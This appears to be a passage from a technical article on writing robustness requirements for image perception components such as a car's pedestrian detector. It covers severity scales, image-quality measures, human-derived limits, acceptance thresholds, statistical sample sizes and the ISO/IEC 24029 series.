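Any laboratory can reproduce a strength of added noise given in decibels. Image tests usually give a severity level from 1 to 5 instead. If a car maker's contract requires the detector to work in fog up to severity 3, the tolerated range is still undefined, because the supplier can choose the program that defines level 3.

### Why "severity 3" is not a specification

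A severity level is a position in a list of settings, such as blur widths or noise strengths, chosen by whoever writes the program. Robustness benchmarks mostly use fixed settings that stress models. Researchers who study image quality space their levels so that each step looks about equally large to a person. Becker and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applied two functions named "Gaussian blur" to the same photograph, one from ImageNet-C and the other from ARNIQA, a method for scoring image quality. At the same level, the results differ both visibly and when measured.

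The taxonomy sorts perturbations into twelve groups by the stage that causes them and their visible effect, such as noise, blur or obstruction. The researchers keep each program's existing levels instead of replacing them with a universal scale. They use three scores that compare the altered image with the original to measure how much each level changes it.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two images:

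PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller change. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels has a mean squared error of 100 and therefore a PSNR of 28 dB. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels also gives 28 dB, though few people would notice it.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in both images:

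SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance, and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal activations, weighted to agree with people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0.

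The table gives some of Becker and colleagues' measurements for ImageNet-C's perturbations at level 3, on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with annotated objects.

| Perturbation, level 3 | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian blur | 22.9 | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| Colour saturation | 22.9 | 0.050 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.51 |
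| Brightness | 12.9 | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.31 |

Fog is the strongest of these by PSNR, brightness by SSIM, and noise by LPIPS, so an engineer who wants equally strong perturbations has to specify the measure.

The steps between levels are uneven too. For Gaussian blur, PSNR falls by 3.3 dB from level 1 to level 2 but by only 0.9 dB from level 3 to level 4. SSIM instead falls in three nearly equal steps and then a larger one. On some scales, a higher level can alter the picture less. By LPIPS, level 3 of the saturation change alters it less than level 1 (0.08 against 0.11), and level 5 of the elastic distortion alters it less than level 2 (0.40 against 0.51).

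Two functions with the same name can differ widely at the same level. ImageNet-C's fog has an LPIPS of 0.21 at level 1 and 0.40 at level 5, while a fog function from a collection of simulated camera failures has 0.16 at level 1 and 0.69 at level 5. A supplier who wanted an easy test would pick the camera-failure fog at level 1 and ImageNet-C's fog at level 5.

Measuring the levels can also expose broken tests. The "quantization" function in the ARNIQA set should reduce the number of brightness steps, but its SSIM loss and LPIPS are zero at all five levels, so either the function or the measurement is faulty. If the function does nothing, a detector that passes level 5 has only passed the clean-image test again.

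SSIM scores for the same perturbation can differ widely between papers. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for some of the same perturbations on ImageNet photographs. For level 5 motion blur, its PSNR of 18.0 dB is close to Becker and colleagues' 18.5 dB. Its SSIM, however, is 0.47, while Becker and colleagues' figures imply about 0.95. The choice of photographs can hardly explain this gap. Different settings in the SSIM calculation, such as the constants, are a more likely cause. A contract that sets a limit in SSIM would therefore have to name the program that computes it.

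### Measured strength does not predict difficulty

*COCO-Degradation*, the benchmark that Becker and colleagues built on this taxonomy, applies 59 perturbations to 5,000 COCO photographs at five levels each. Of the perturbations, 19 come from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 from image-quality research and 16 from simulated camera and system failures. The main detector, YOLOv10-m, is scored by average precision, averaged over object classes and several thresholds for matching boxes. At the same level, relative losses varied widely with the perturbation and the collection it came from. Under elastic distortion, the losses followed that perturbation's irregular severity scale instead of rising steadily with each level.

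Becker and colleagues also warn that a detector may stay fairly stable up to level 5 and then degrade sharply. To test beyond level 5, they extend the scale in equal steps of measured strength. But most programs have no setting above level 5, so the tester has to apply the perturbation twice, and the result is no longer the original benchmark. Their software can also translate levels between programs. It measures a perturbation on a sample of photographs and selects the existing level closest to the requested strength, but with only five levels, the closest may still be noticeably stronger or weaker than requested.

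They present the three scores as descriptions of the images, not predictions of model performance, and other results support that caution. Zhang and colleagues designed six sensor faults and, before running any model, adjusted the levels so that PSNR fell from about 25 dB at level 1 to about 12 dB at level 5. At level 5, covering parts of the photograph with blocks gave a PSNR of 11.8 dB and ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise gave 13.4 dB, so the blocks did more damage by this measure. Yet three image classifiers were right on 47% to 54% of the blocked images and only 5% to 9% of the noisy ones.

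Two kinds of noise can also differ in the level at which accuracy starts to drop. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations, reports that CLIP's accuracy visibly drops from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under photon noise. In Becker and colleagues' measurements, the two have almost the same PSNR at level 3, 15.8 and 15.6 dB.

Image quality scores that need no clean original would be convenient for judging recordings from the road, but four of them predicted classifier accuracy poorly on ImageNet-C. Drenkow and Unberath (2025) tested them with three classifiers in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*. Across the 75 combinations of perturbation and level, the rank correlation between quality and accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.43. For single images, the scores predicted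 whether the classifier would be right little better than chance. Drenkow and Unberath attribute this to the score and the classifier responding to different features of the image. They also argue formally that the two are independent once the image is given, but this adds little to the measurements, because both are fixed for any given image, however closely they are related across images.

A score for the whole picture can also be misleading when the object that matters is small. In an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 250 pixels, each 40 levels darker than the road. If a program paints over the pedestrian with road, the MSE is 250 × 40² / 600,000, or 0.67, and the PSNR is about 50 dB, which is a nearly perfect score for a picture that has lost the pedestrian.

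Image-quality scores are still useful for checking a scale. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's search-and-rescue benchmark, every perturbation has a measurable image statistic that should change steadily from level 1 to level 3, and eight of the nine perturbations pass this check directly. The check uses the average over the images, so a single image can still break the order. The benchmark also sets blur lengths per 1,000 pixels of the image's longer side. A 10-pixel blur on a 1,000-pixel frame becomes 40 pixels on a 4,000-pixel frame, so each level keeps the same relative blur when the camera resolution changes.

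### Limits from the operating domain

Physical units avoid most of these problems because the requirement exists before anyone chooses a program. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification from the British standards body BSI, lists the units for describing where an automated vehicle may drive: lux for light, millimetres per hour for rain, kilometres for distance and metres per second for speed. It requires developers to demonstrate test procedures for the conditions they claim to cover but lets them design those procedures.

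The limit on one condition can depend on another. In Khastgir's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. Speed matters for perception tests because it determines how far ahead the component has to see. Suppose the car in the invented example reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². It stops in 21 m from 50 km/h and in 69 m from 100 km/h. In fog with 100 m visibility, a pedestrian keeps about 53% of the contrast at 21 m but only 13% at 69 m, so "fog down to 100 m visibility" is a much harder requirement for a motorway car than for a city car. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the city car needs 35 m to stop, and a pedestrian at that distance keeps 35% of the contrast.

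Light needs a similar conversion, because the camera partly compensates for darkness. Suppose the camera took the nominal photograph at 10,000 lux with an exposure of 1/1,000 s, and the requirement extends down to 10 lux, a thousandth of the light. If the camera lengthens its exposure to 1/50 s, it collects light for 20 times as long, so each pixel receives a fiftieth of the photons. A pixel that received 10,000 photons now receives 200, and its signal-to-noise ratio drops from 100 to about 14. The tester should therefore darken the raw image by a factor of 50, not 1,000, and add the motion blur of the longer exposure.

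Rainfall figures are ambiguous unless they state the period over which the rain was measured. If 10 mm falls in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly total is that of moderate rain, but the car drives through rain at 60 mm per hour for those ten minutes. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), BSI has since turned the specification into a guide to the international standard ISO 34503. The guide covers how to describe variation in rain and wind over space and time, according to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*.

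Physical limits work only for conditions that the simulator can express in the same units. A requirement in lux and millimetres also does not cover faults such as a scratched lens or a damaged cable. For these, the engineer needs another basis for the limit, such as the number of failed pixels that the manufacturer tolerates before replacing a camera. Even within a physical limit, the task may be impossible, because thick fog can hide a distant pedestrian completely.

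### Limits of the sensor

An engineer can estimate when a disturbance leaves too little information in a recording to detect an object. For example, a coat might differ from the road by 40 brightness levels in clear air. In fog with 100 m visibility, that difference falls to 40 · exp(−0.03d) at a distance of d metres. If the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 3 levels, the difference equals the noise's standard deviation at about 86 m.

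This boundary is approximate, because a detector can combine pixels. Averaging nine pixels with independent noise reduces the noise to 1 level, and the difference then equals the noise at 123 m. A larger pedestrian covers more pixels and remains detectable at a greater distance. The calculation is most useful for showing when a requirement cannot realistically be met.

The sensor limits the range the component can tolerate, but the required range should depend on what the car needs. If the car needs to see 69 m ahead and the camera can see 120 m, the requirement stays at 69 m, and testing beyond that only measures the margin. If the camera can see only 50 m, the car maker has to change the camera, the speed or the operating domain. Setting the requirement at 50 m would hide that problem.

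### What people can still recognise

People have long been the reference for judging cameras. In one established test for thermal imagers, observers report which way small triangles point. Hu and colleagues also use human judgment as the reference for machine vision. They propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's decision either, and they turn this into a requirement that a program can check.

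They began with 50 image alterations from Albumentations and ImageNet-C and compared them with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Of these, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept eight, each for a different hazard.

The settings of different alterations have no common scale, and one setting can have opposite effects on two images. Brightening helps a dark photograph and spoils a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible change from the original x to the altered image x′:

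Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0, if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

VSNR, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, is infinite when a person could not see the change. VIF, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and exceeds 1 when the change improves the picture. Δᵥ is therefore 0 for invisible changes and improvements, and it approaches 1 as the information disappears. For example, a brightened photograph of a car scores 0.51 and a defocused one 0.985. Δᵥ suits noise, blur, and changes of contrast or colour, but not rotation or stretching.

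For correctness-preservation, the requirement is

m(f, f*, P_c) ≥ m(f, f*, P_X)

where f is the component, f* gives the true answers, and m is a performance measure such as accuracy. P_X is the distribution of nominal images, and P_c is the distribution of altered images with Δᵥ ≤ t_c, the limit up to which people's accuracy holds. In words, average accuracy over the whole human-tolerated range must be at least as high as on the nominal images.

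For prediction-preservation, it is

s(f, P_p) ≥ s(f, P_ε)

where s is the average similarity between the outputs on the nominal and altered versions of an image. For a classifier, it is the share of labels that agree. P_p covers pairs with Δᵥ ≤ t_p, a separate limit up to which people's answers stay the same. A comparison of nominal images with themselves would set the target at 100%, so the right-hand side uses P_ε, the pairs with the smallest visible changes.

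About 2,000 people supplied the data for the limits through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain, and then chose "car" or "not car". The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs for each of the eight alterations. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so memory could not help. However, this means that human "agreement" compares the answers of different people, who may disagree about an unaltered image too.

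Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by Δᵥ, divided them into intervals, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where people's performance fell significantly.

| Alteration | Limit for correctness, t_c | Limit for predictions, t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
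| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a component must therefore keep its accuracy up to a visible change of 0.84 and its predictions up to 0.91. The brightness limits are less certain because Hu and colleagues' table gives 0.87 for both, while their text gives 0.80 for accuracy and 0.86 for predictions. Anyone who copies the accuracy limit into a requirement has to settle which figure is right, since images with a visible change between 0.80 and 0.87 are covered by the table's limit but not by the text's.

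The limits stayed stable when Hu and colleagues recomputed them from random subsets with 60% of the images, but they do not apply to other kinds of image. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny, blurry images, the frost limit for correctness is 0.61, for example. Hu and colleagues say engineers must collect human data for each combination of task, type of image and alteration.

If a significance test is used to find the limit, the result depends partly on the size of the experiment. The tolerated range narrows as the number of answers per interval grows, because smaller drops in human accuracy become significant, and with enough answers even a tiny drop would end the range. Choosing an acceptable drop in advance, such as two percentage points, would remove this dependence.

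### The check on ResNet50

To check a component, Hu and colleagues draw nominal images at random, alter them within the human-tolerated range and estimate the loss of performance. For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise they drew 200 batches of 50 images. Accuracy at telling cars from other objects fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, an estimated loss of 0.0045 with a standard error of 0.0061. The requirement allows no loss, and they ask for 95% confidence. The upper end of the one-sided interval is

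0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

This is above zero, so the test has not demonstrated that ResNet50 satisfies the requirement. They conclude that it does not satisfy the requirement, but the true loss could be zero, because the estimated loss is smaller than its standard error and the corresponding lower bound is −0.0055. The true loss could also be zero for predictions, where the estimated loss is 0.0011 and the standard error is 0.0045.

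None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but the rule makes failure likely even for excellent models. A component that truly loses no performance on altered images will pass only about one test in 20, because its estimated performance must be clearly better on those images than on nominal ones. A requirement that permits a small, stated loss avoids this problem.

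The method shows that the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, covers less than the range that people tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus and frost, and goes beyond it for brightness. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark without being tested on some images that people recognize easily.

Hu and colleagues also argue that checking predictions can reveal failures that accuracy misses. In their results on compressed CIFAR-10 images, one model ranks second of seven by loss of accuracy but last by loss of agreement. However, the same results include a model whose accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points while only 2.3% of its answers changed. That is impossible on the same images, since every correct answer lost is a changed answer. Some of the figures may be in the wrong rows, so the example is weak evidence, though the argument is otherwise sound.

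### From one limit to a curve

A single limit does not show how performance declines on the way to it. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to the whole range from Δᵥ = 0 to Δᵥ = 1. They tested 14 alterations with 7,718 people, who again saw each image for 200 milliseconds but chose among 16 categories. For people and for each model, they plotted accuracy against visible change and fitted a smooth curve. The area under the curve is the average accuracy when every degree of visible change counts equally.

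Two indices compare a model with people. The first measures how much of the human performance the model reproduces:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

A value of 1 means the model is at least as good as people at every degree of change. The other index, MRSI, is the area between the two curves where the model outperforms people, divided by the total area under the model's curve. A model can do worse than people on mild changes and better on severe ones, and these differences would offset each other in a single average.

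Under median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 53% accuracy and had an HMRI of 0.635. The model never outperformed humans, so the human average must have been about 84%. Shen and colleagues then trained the model further on roughly 12,000 median-blurred images, which raised its HMRI to 0.83. So part of the gap came from the model's unfamiliarity with median blur, though the gain does not show that it would cope better with other alterations.

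No model matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, three of the 21 models predicted as consistently as people did. The same three were more accurate than people above a visible change of about 0.85, where human accuracy falls quickly. Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and models is larger than earlier benchmarks indicated.

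One reason is that the images chosen for those benchmarks cover the scale of visible change unevenly. Shen and colleagues divided this scale into 40 equal intervals. ImageNet-C had at least 20 images in only 33% of the intervals for motion blur and 59% for brightness, the highest share among nine alterations. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images below 0.5 on the scale. Two versions of the NoisyMix model had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noise but differed on the continuous scale.

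For setting a requirement, the curve of performance against visible change is more useful than its average. The average gives nearly destroyed images the same weight as slightly blurred ones, regardless of the operating domain. In one test with uniform noise, the larger of two related models was closer to human performance up to a visible change of 0.8, and the smaller one did better beyond that. If the component only has to work up to 0.8, the results above that level are irrelevant.

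People's performance curves were statistically indistinguishable across four types of noise, and across five types of blur, so one human experiment could set the limit for each group. The models still need a separate test for each type, because most of them handled heavy uniform noise better than heavy Gaussian noise.

### Is human performance the right standard?

People also fail to see pedestrians in fog, so a detector can match them and still not meet the car's safety needs, which should determine the car maker's requirement. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested fog, so their data would not give the car maker a fog limit anyway. Hu and colleagues treat human performance as a minimum. On that reading, the operating domain sets the range of disturbance the detector must tolerate, and human data identify inexcusable failures. If the car needs to detect a pedestrian whom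 people cannot see, the car maker should lower the car's speed or add another sensor rather than make the test more lenient.

For some sensors, human sight can't show how strong a disturbance the component should tolerate. A lidar measures distances in complete darkness, a thermal camera can show a warm body against a cold road, and nobody can identify a radio signal's modulation by looking at its samples. Even with ordinary images, human performance may no longer be the upper limit. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people on images with six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and shifted strips. These distortions are rare even in the huge collections of web images used for training.

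This test differs from Shen and colleagues' in almost every important way, which explains why the results seem to conflict. Li, Klein and colleagues chose distortions that are also hard for people, and made the strongest level so severe that either people or a reference model could only guess. Shen and colleagues used ordinary noise, blur and colour changes, which people handle well. Whether models have caught up with people therefore depends on the distortion. A tester who discards every image that people cannot read would miss cases where the model is better.

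Another difficulty is that Hu and colleagues' participants saw a still photograph for a fifth of a second, whereas a driver watches a moving scene for seconds, expects pedestrians near a crossing and can slow down when unsure. Hu and colleagues defend the short exposure as fairer to a network, which processes the image in a single pass. It also makes the standard lenient, since people with more time would presumably tolerate stronger changes. Li, Klein and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds.

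The choice of task has the opposite effect. A car that fills much of a photograph stays recognisable under blur that would erase a pedestrian 10 pixels wide. A limit derived from car photographs could therefore require a detector to find pedestrians whom no person could see. These two errors will not cancel predictably, so the published limits should not be copied directly into a requirement for pedestrian detection.

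The experiment is short enough to repeat for the real task. Hu and colleagues count only 1,000 seconds of viewing time per alteration, and Shen and colleagues put a full experiment at about five and a half hours. The car maker could show people images from its own camera, with pedestrians at 20, 40 and 70 m in simulated fog, and give them as long as a driver would have. This would produce a separate limit for each distance, in metres of visibility, which the engineers could compare directly with the stopping distances.

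## How much loss is allowed and how many tests show it

Once the car maker has a visibility limit for each distance, it has to decide how many pedestrians the detector may miss within those limits. It also has to test the detector on enough pedestrians to tell whether it meets the requirement or falls just short.

### Four forms of acceptance threshold

In an invented test, a detector finds 97% of pedestrians in clear air, 95% in rain, 94% at dusk and 86% in fog. Most of the pedestrians it misses in fog are far away. It misses 0.8% of those who are in the car's path and within its stopping distance. Whether the detector passes depends on how the acceptance threshold is defined.

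| Form | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum average performance | 90% | 93% | Pass |
| Maximum drop from nominal | 10 points | 11 points | Fail |
| Minimum in the worst condition | 85% | 86% | Pass |
| Maximum rate of dangerous errors | 0.5% | 0.8% | Fail |

The average depends on how much each condition counts. The table weights the four conditions equally. If the tester weights them by driving time, with 80% clear air, 12% rain, 6% dusk and 2% fog, the average rises to 96.4%, and even a detector that detected no one in fog would average 94.6%.

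A maximum drop penalises a detector for performing well in clear air. A detector that found 70% of pedestrians in clear air and 68% in fog would pass, while one that found more in both conditions could fail because its drop was larger. The draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029 (ISO, 2025) nevertheless uses a maximum drop as one of its tests. It treats performance and robustness as separate properties, so a buyer who uses a maximum drop should also set a minimum performance.

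*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the procedure of Confiance.ai, a French research programme. This procedure also starts from a maximum deviation from nominal behaviour at a stated strength of perturbation. If the component exceeds the limit only slightly, the engineer can weaken the perturbation until the component passes. This is a good way to find out what a component tolerates, but in an acceptance test it would narrow the range of perturbations the component has to tolerate to those it can already handle.

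The worst-condition form protects the pedestrian in fog, but it depends on which conditions the tester includes. The dangerous-error form is closest to the harm the car maker wants to prevent, but it requires a definition of a dangerous error. It needs the most tests because such errors should be rare.

ISO's draft requires engineers to set and justify the threshold before the assessment. If they have no threshold when the project starts, they can set one during development, taking a baseline evaluation into account. A weak baseline could lead to a lenient threshold, which is a reason to derive the threshold from the hazard instead.

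### From a collision to a missed-detection rate

The hazard is that a car fails to brake in fog and hits a pedestrian. Suppose the car maker has 100,000 cars on the road, and each spends 20 hours a year in fog. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian without the driver's help once in every 1,000 of those hours, the fleet has 2,000 such encounters a year. If the safety goal allows at most two collisions a year from missed pedestrians, the fleet can miss at most 2 pedestrians in 2,000 encounters, or 0.1%.

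The car also has a radar, and it brakes if either sensor detects the pedestrian. If the radar misses 2% of pedestrians, the camera can miss up to 5%, because 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so it has to detect at least 95%.

This calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Fog barely affects radar, so fog alone is unlikely to make both fail. But a child half hidden behind a parked car may be hard for both to detect. The calculation should therefore use the radar's miss rate among pedestrians the camera has missed. If that rate is 10% rather than 2%, the camera can be allowed to miss only 1% of pedestrians.

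### One complete requirement

On a wet road, the city car in the earlier example needs 35 m to stop from 50 km/h. The car maker could write its fog requirement as follows:

> The detector shall find at least 95% of annotated pedestrians 35 to 40 m from the camera in daylight images from the test car, with simulated fog at visibilities of 100, 150, 250 and 500 m. A pedestrian counts as found if an output box above the fixed confidence cut-off has an intersection over union of at least 0.3 with the annotation. At each visibility, the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on this rate, calculated from one image per pedestrian, shall be at least 95%.

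The condition is daylight fog, and the range is visibility down to 100 m. The measure is the share of pedestrians found, and the threshold is 95%. The requirement's last sentence sets the confidence level. Dusk and rain need separate requirements.

Testing each visibility separately prevents good results in thin fog from hiding poor ones at 100 m. The overlap rule is looser than the common cut-off of 0.5, which is too strict for a pedestrian only about 14 pixels wide.

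A detector that covered every image with boxes would meet this requirement, so the car maker also has to limit false alarms. The requirement reduces each encounter to a single image, taken near the last moment when braking can prevent the collision. The detector may have found the pedestrian earlier, or the car may need several detections in a row before it brakes, so the car maker has to check the 95% figure on whole image sequences.

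### How many pedestrians to test

A detector that finds 960 of 1,000 pedestrians has a measured rate of 96%, but a detector with a true rate of 95% could reach that by luck. A lower confidence bound allows for this. The Wilson bound is

L = [p̂ + z²/2n − z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of independent tests and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. L is roughly the lowest true rate that would still produce a result this good in one test out of 20.

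For 960 of 1,000, L is about 94.9%, so the test has not shown whether the detector meets the requirement. For 1,920 of 2,000, the measured rate is the same but L is about 95.2%, so the detector passes.

A good detector can easily fail a small test. The table shows how many pedestrians it has to find for L to reach 95%, and the chance that it will find that many.

| Pedestrians tested | Number it must find | Chance of passing if the true rate is 96% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% |
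|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 292 | 15% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 962 | 41% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 1,917 | 66% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 2,870 | 84% | over 99% |

A supplier whose detector is only slightly better than required therefore needs about ten times as many pedestrians in its test data as one whose detector is clearly better. More data does not help a detector that is exactly at the limit. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, a component without any loss is exactly at the limit.

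Without the radar, the camera would have to keep its own miss rate below 0.1%. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1% has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n independent tests without a miss. This chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so the car maker needs about 3,000 tests without a miss. In general, after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

One miss raises the number of tests required to about 4,740. The detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 3,000 tests without a miss only 22% of the time, rising to 74% with a true miss rate of 0.01%.

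### Comparing the same pedestrians in clear air and fog

If the requirement limits the drop from nominal performance, the tester should compare results for each pedestrian separately. ISO's draft calls a normal input and an altered one a minimal pair if they differ only in the property under test, such as a clear photograph and a foggy copy of it.

Suppose the detector finds 970 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear air and 940 in fog, a drop of 3 percentage points. Treating these as two separate samples gives a standard error of

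√(0.97 × 0.03/1,000 + 0.94 × 0.06/1,000) = 0.92 points

so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is 3 + 1.645 × 0.92, or about 4.5 points. But the results come from the same people. If fog made the detector lose 32 pedestrians and gain 2, the other 966 results did not change. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b is the number lost and c the number gained. This gives 0.58 points and an upper bound of about 3.9. With a limit of 4 points, the detector passes the paired comparison and fails the unpaired one on the same data.

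Pairing helps less when many results change in both directions. The earlier classifier changed about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so even with pairing, its loss would be more uncertain than the small drop in accuracy suggests.

### Many copies of one image

Simulation can easily produce 2,000 test images from 100 photographs by adding 20 different fog patterns to each, but these are not 2,000 independent tests. If a pedestrian in one photograph wears a grey coat in front of a grey wall, the detector will probably miss the pedestrian in most of the 20 copies, and the copies provide little information about how well it detects people in other coats.

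The effective number of tests is approximately

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of copies per photograph and ρ is the correlation between the results for two copies of the same photograph. With 20 copies and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 tests are worth about 190. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 1,920 of them, the Wilson lower bound is then about 93.0% instead of 95.2%, and the detector no longer passes. More copies hardly help, because at this correlation 100 photographs can never be worth more than 200 independent tests.

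The same problem affects consecutive video frames and, to a lesser extent, photographs of different people on one street. The tester can remedy it by using each pedestrian once per condition, or by averaging the results for each photograph and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. Copies remain useful for studying effects that vary at random, such as where drops land on the lens, but covering a wider range of people and places requires new recordings.

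Under ISO's draft, engineers should also keep the test photographs semantically independent of the training data as far as practical, so a new frame of a street already in the training set is a poor test image.

### Many conditions

Testing a requirement that covers 20 conditions can produce a false pass, which accepts a component that does not meet the requirement, or a false alarm, which rejects one that does. Which error becomes more common depends on how the tester combines the results.

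False alarms accumulate when the component has to pass in every condition. If a good detector has a 95% chance of passing each condition and the results are independent, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the test rejects it 64% of the time. False passes do not accumulate, because a detector that falls short in only one condition still passes that condition by luck at most about 5% of the time. The tester therefore needs more data for each condition, but not a stricter confidence level. For a detector with a true rate of 97% in every condition, about 830 pedestrians give a 90% chance of passing one condition, and about 1,600 per condition give a 90% chance of passing all 20. The same 1,600 people can be used in every condition, which makes the results correlated and usually makes a false alarm somewhat less likely.

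The risk of a false pass grows when a supplier tests 20 conditions and advertises only the ones the detector passed. If the detector is just below the limit in all of them, it has about a 64% chance of passing at least one by luck. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of conditions, which raises the confidence level for each from 95% to 99.75%. Repeating a failed test with new images also raises this risk. A detector just below the limit has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good enough raises the risk too, so tests that can stop early need a stopping rule that accounts for this.

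Comparing the lowest raw score with the threshold causes errors even without confidence bounds. If a detector has a true detection rate of 96% in each of 20 conditions, and the tester uses a different set of 1,000 pedestrians for each, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will typically be about 94.8%. A tester who looks only at that figure would wrongly conclude that the detector performs worse in one condition.

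### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), the second part of the series, covers formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. The engineer describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement in mathematical form and runs a program that looks for a proof. The program returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

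For stability, which corresponds to prediction-preservation, the standard requires the engineer to define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property that should hold. Its example of a local property is that a network still recognises a car after the photograph is rotated by any angle up to 5°. Sampling cannot guarantee a similar property for the pedestrian detector, because the property would have to hold for one photograph at every visibility from 100 m upwards, including those between the four values in the requirement.

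ISO notes that a local proof does not extend to other photographs. If the program proved the property for 960 of 1,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, the engineer would still need a confidence bound for the next pedestrian, which would again be 94.9%. The proof would also cover only the fog formula, not real fog.

A global property covers all possible inputs. Engineers can define one for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where each input has a meaning and a valid range. A single pixel has no such meaning, so it is hard to specify which combinations of pixels count as a street. According to the standard, formal methods can also have trouble scaling.

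The draft third part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods. It asks engineers to describe the intended domain and the perturbations, and to test the perturbations in meaningful combinations and, where possible, separately. They have to compare the result in each part of the domain with that part's threshold and justify how they divided the domain. After deployment, they have to repeat the assessment regularly on data from actual use, with the same thresholds.

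ISO's draft describes three ways to decide whether a system is robust. The first limits how much performance may drop between expected and unexpected conditions. The second limits the percentage of failed tests. The third limits the estimated probability that the system violates a robustness property. The draft restricts two other methods, based on the geometry of the data and of the network's outputs, to comparisons between models.

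The draft gives no threshold values, number of tests or confidence level. Its second rule compares the measured failure rate directly with the threshold, so the detector that found 960 of 1,000 pedestrians would pass a 5% limit. A detector with no failures in 20 tests would also pass, although its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Engineers can add a confidence bound, but the draft does not require one.

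For very rare failures, the draft refers to methods that search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur at random. In multi-level splitting, the program first finds noise samples that bring the network closer to an error, then searches near those for samples that bring it closer still. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the failure has a probability of one in a million, and the program can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of samples. This estimates how often random noise around a given input causes an error, so the car maker still has to test just as many different pedestrians.

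ISO lists the document as a Draft International Standard at the close-of-voting stage, which the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute dates to 28 April 2026. The text can still change, so a contract that cites it should name the version.

### What laws and sector rules require

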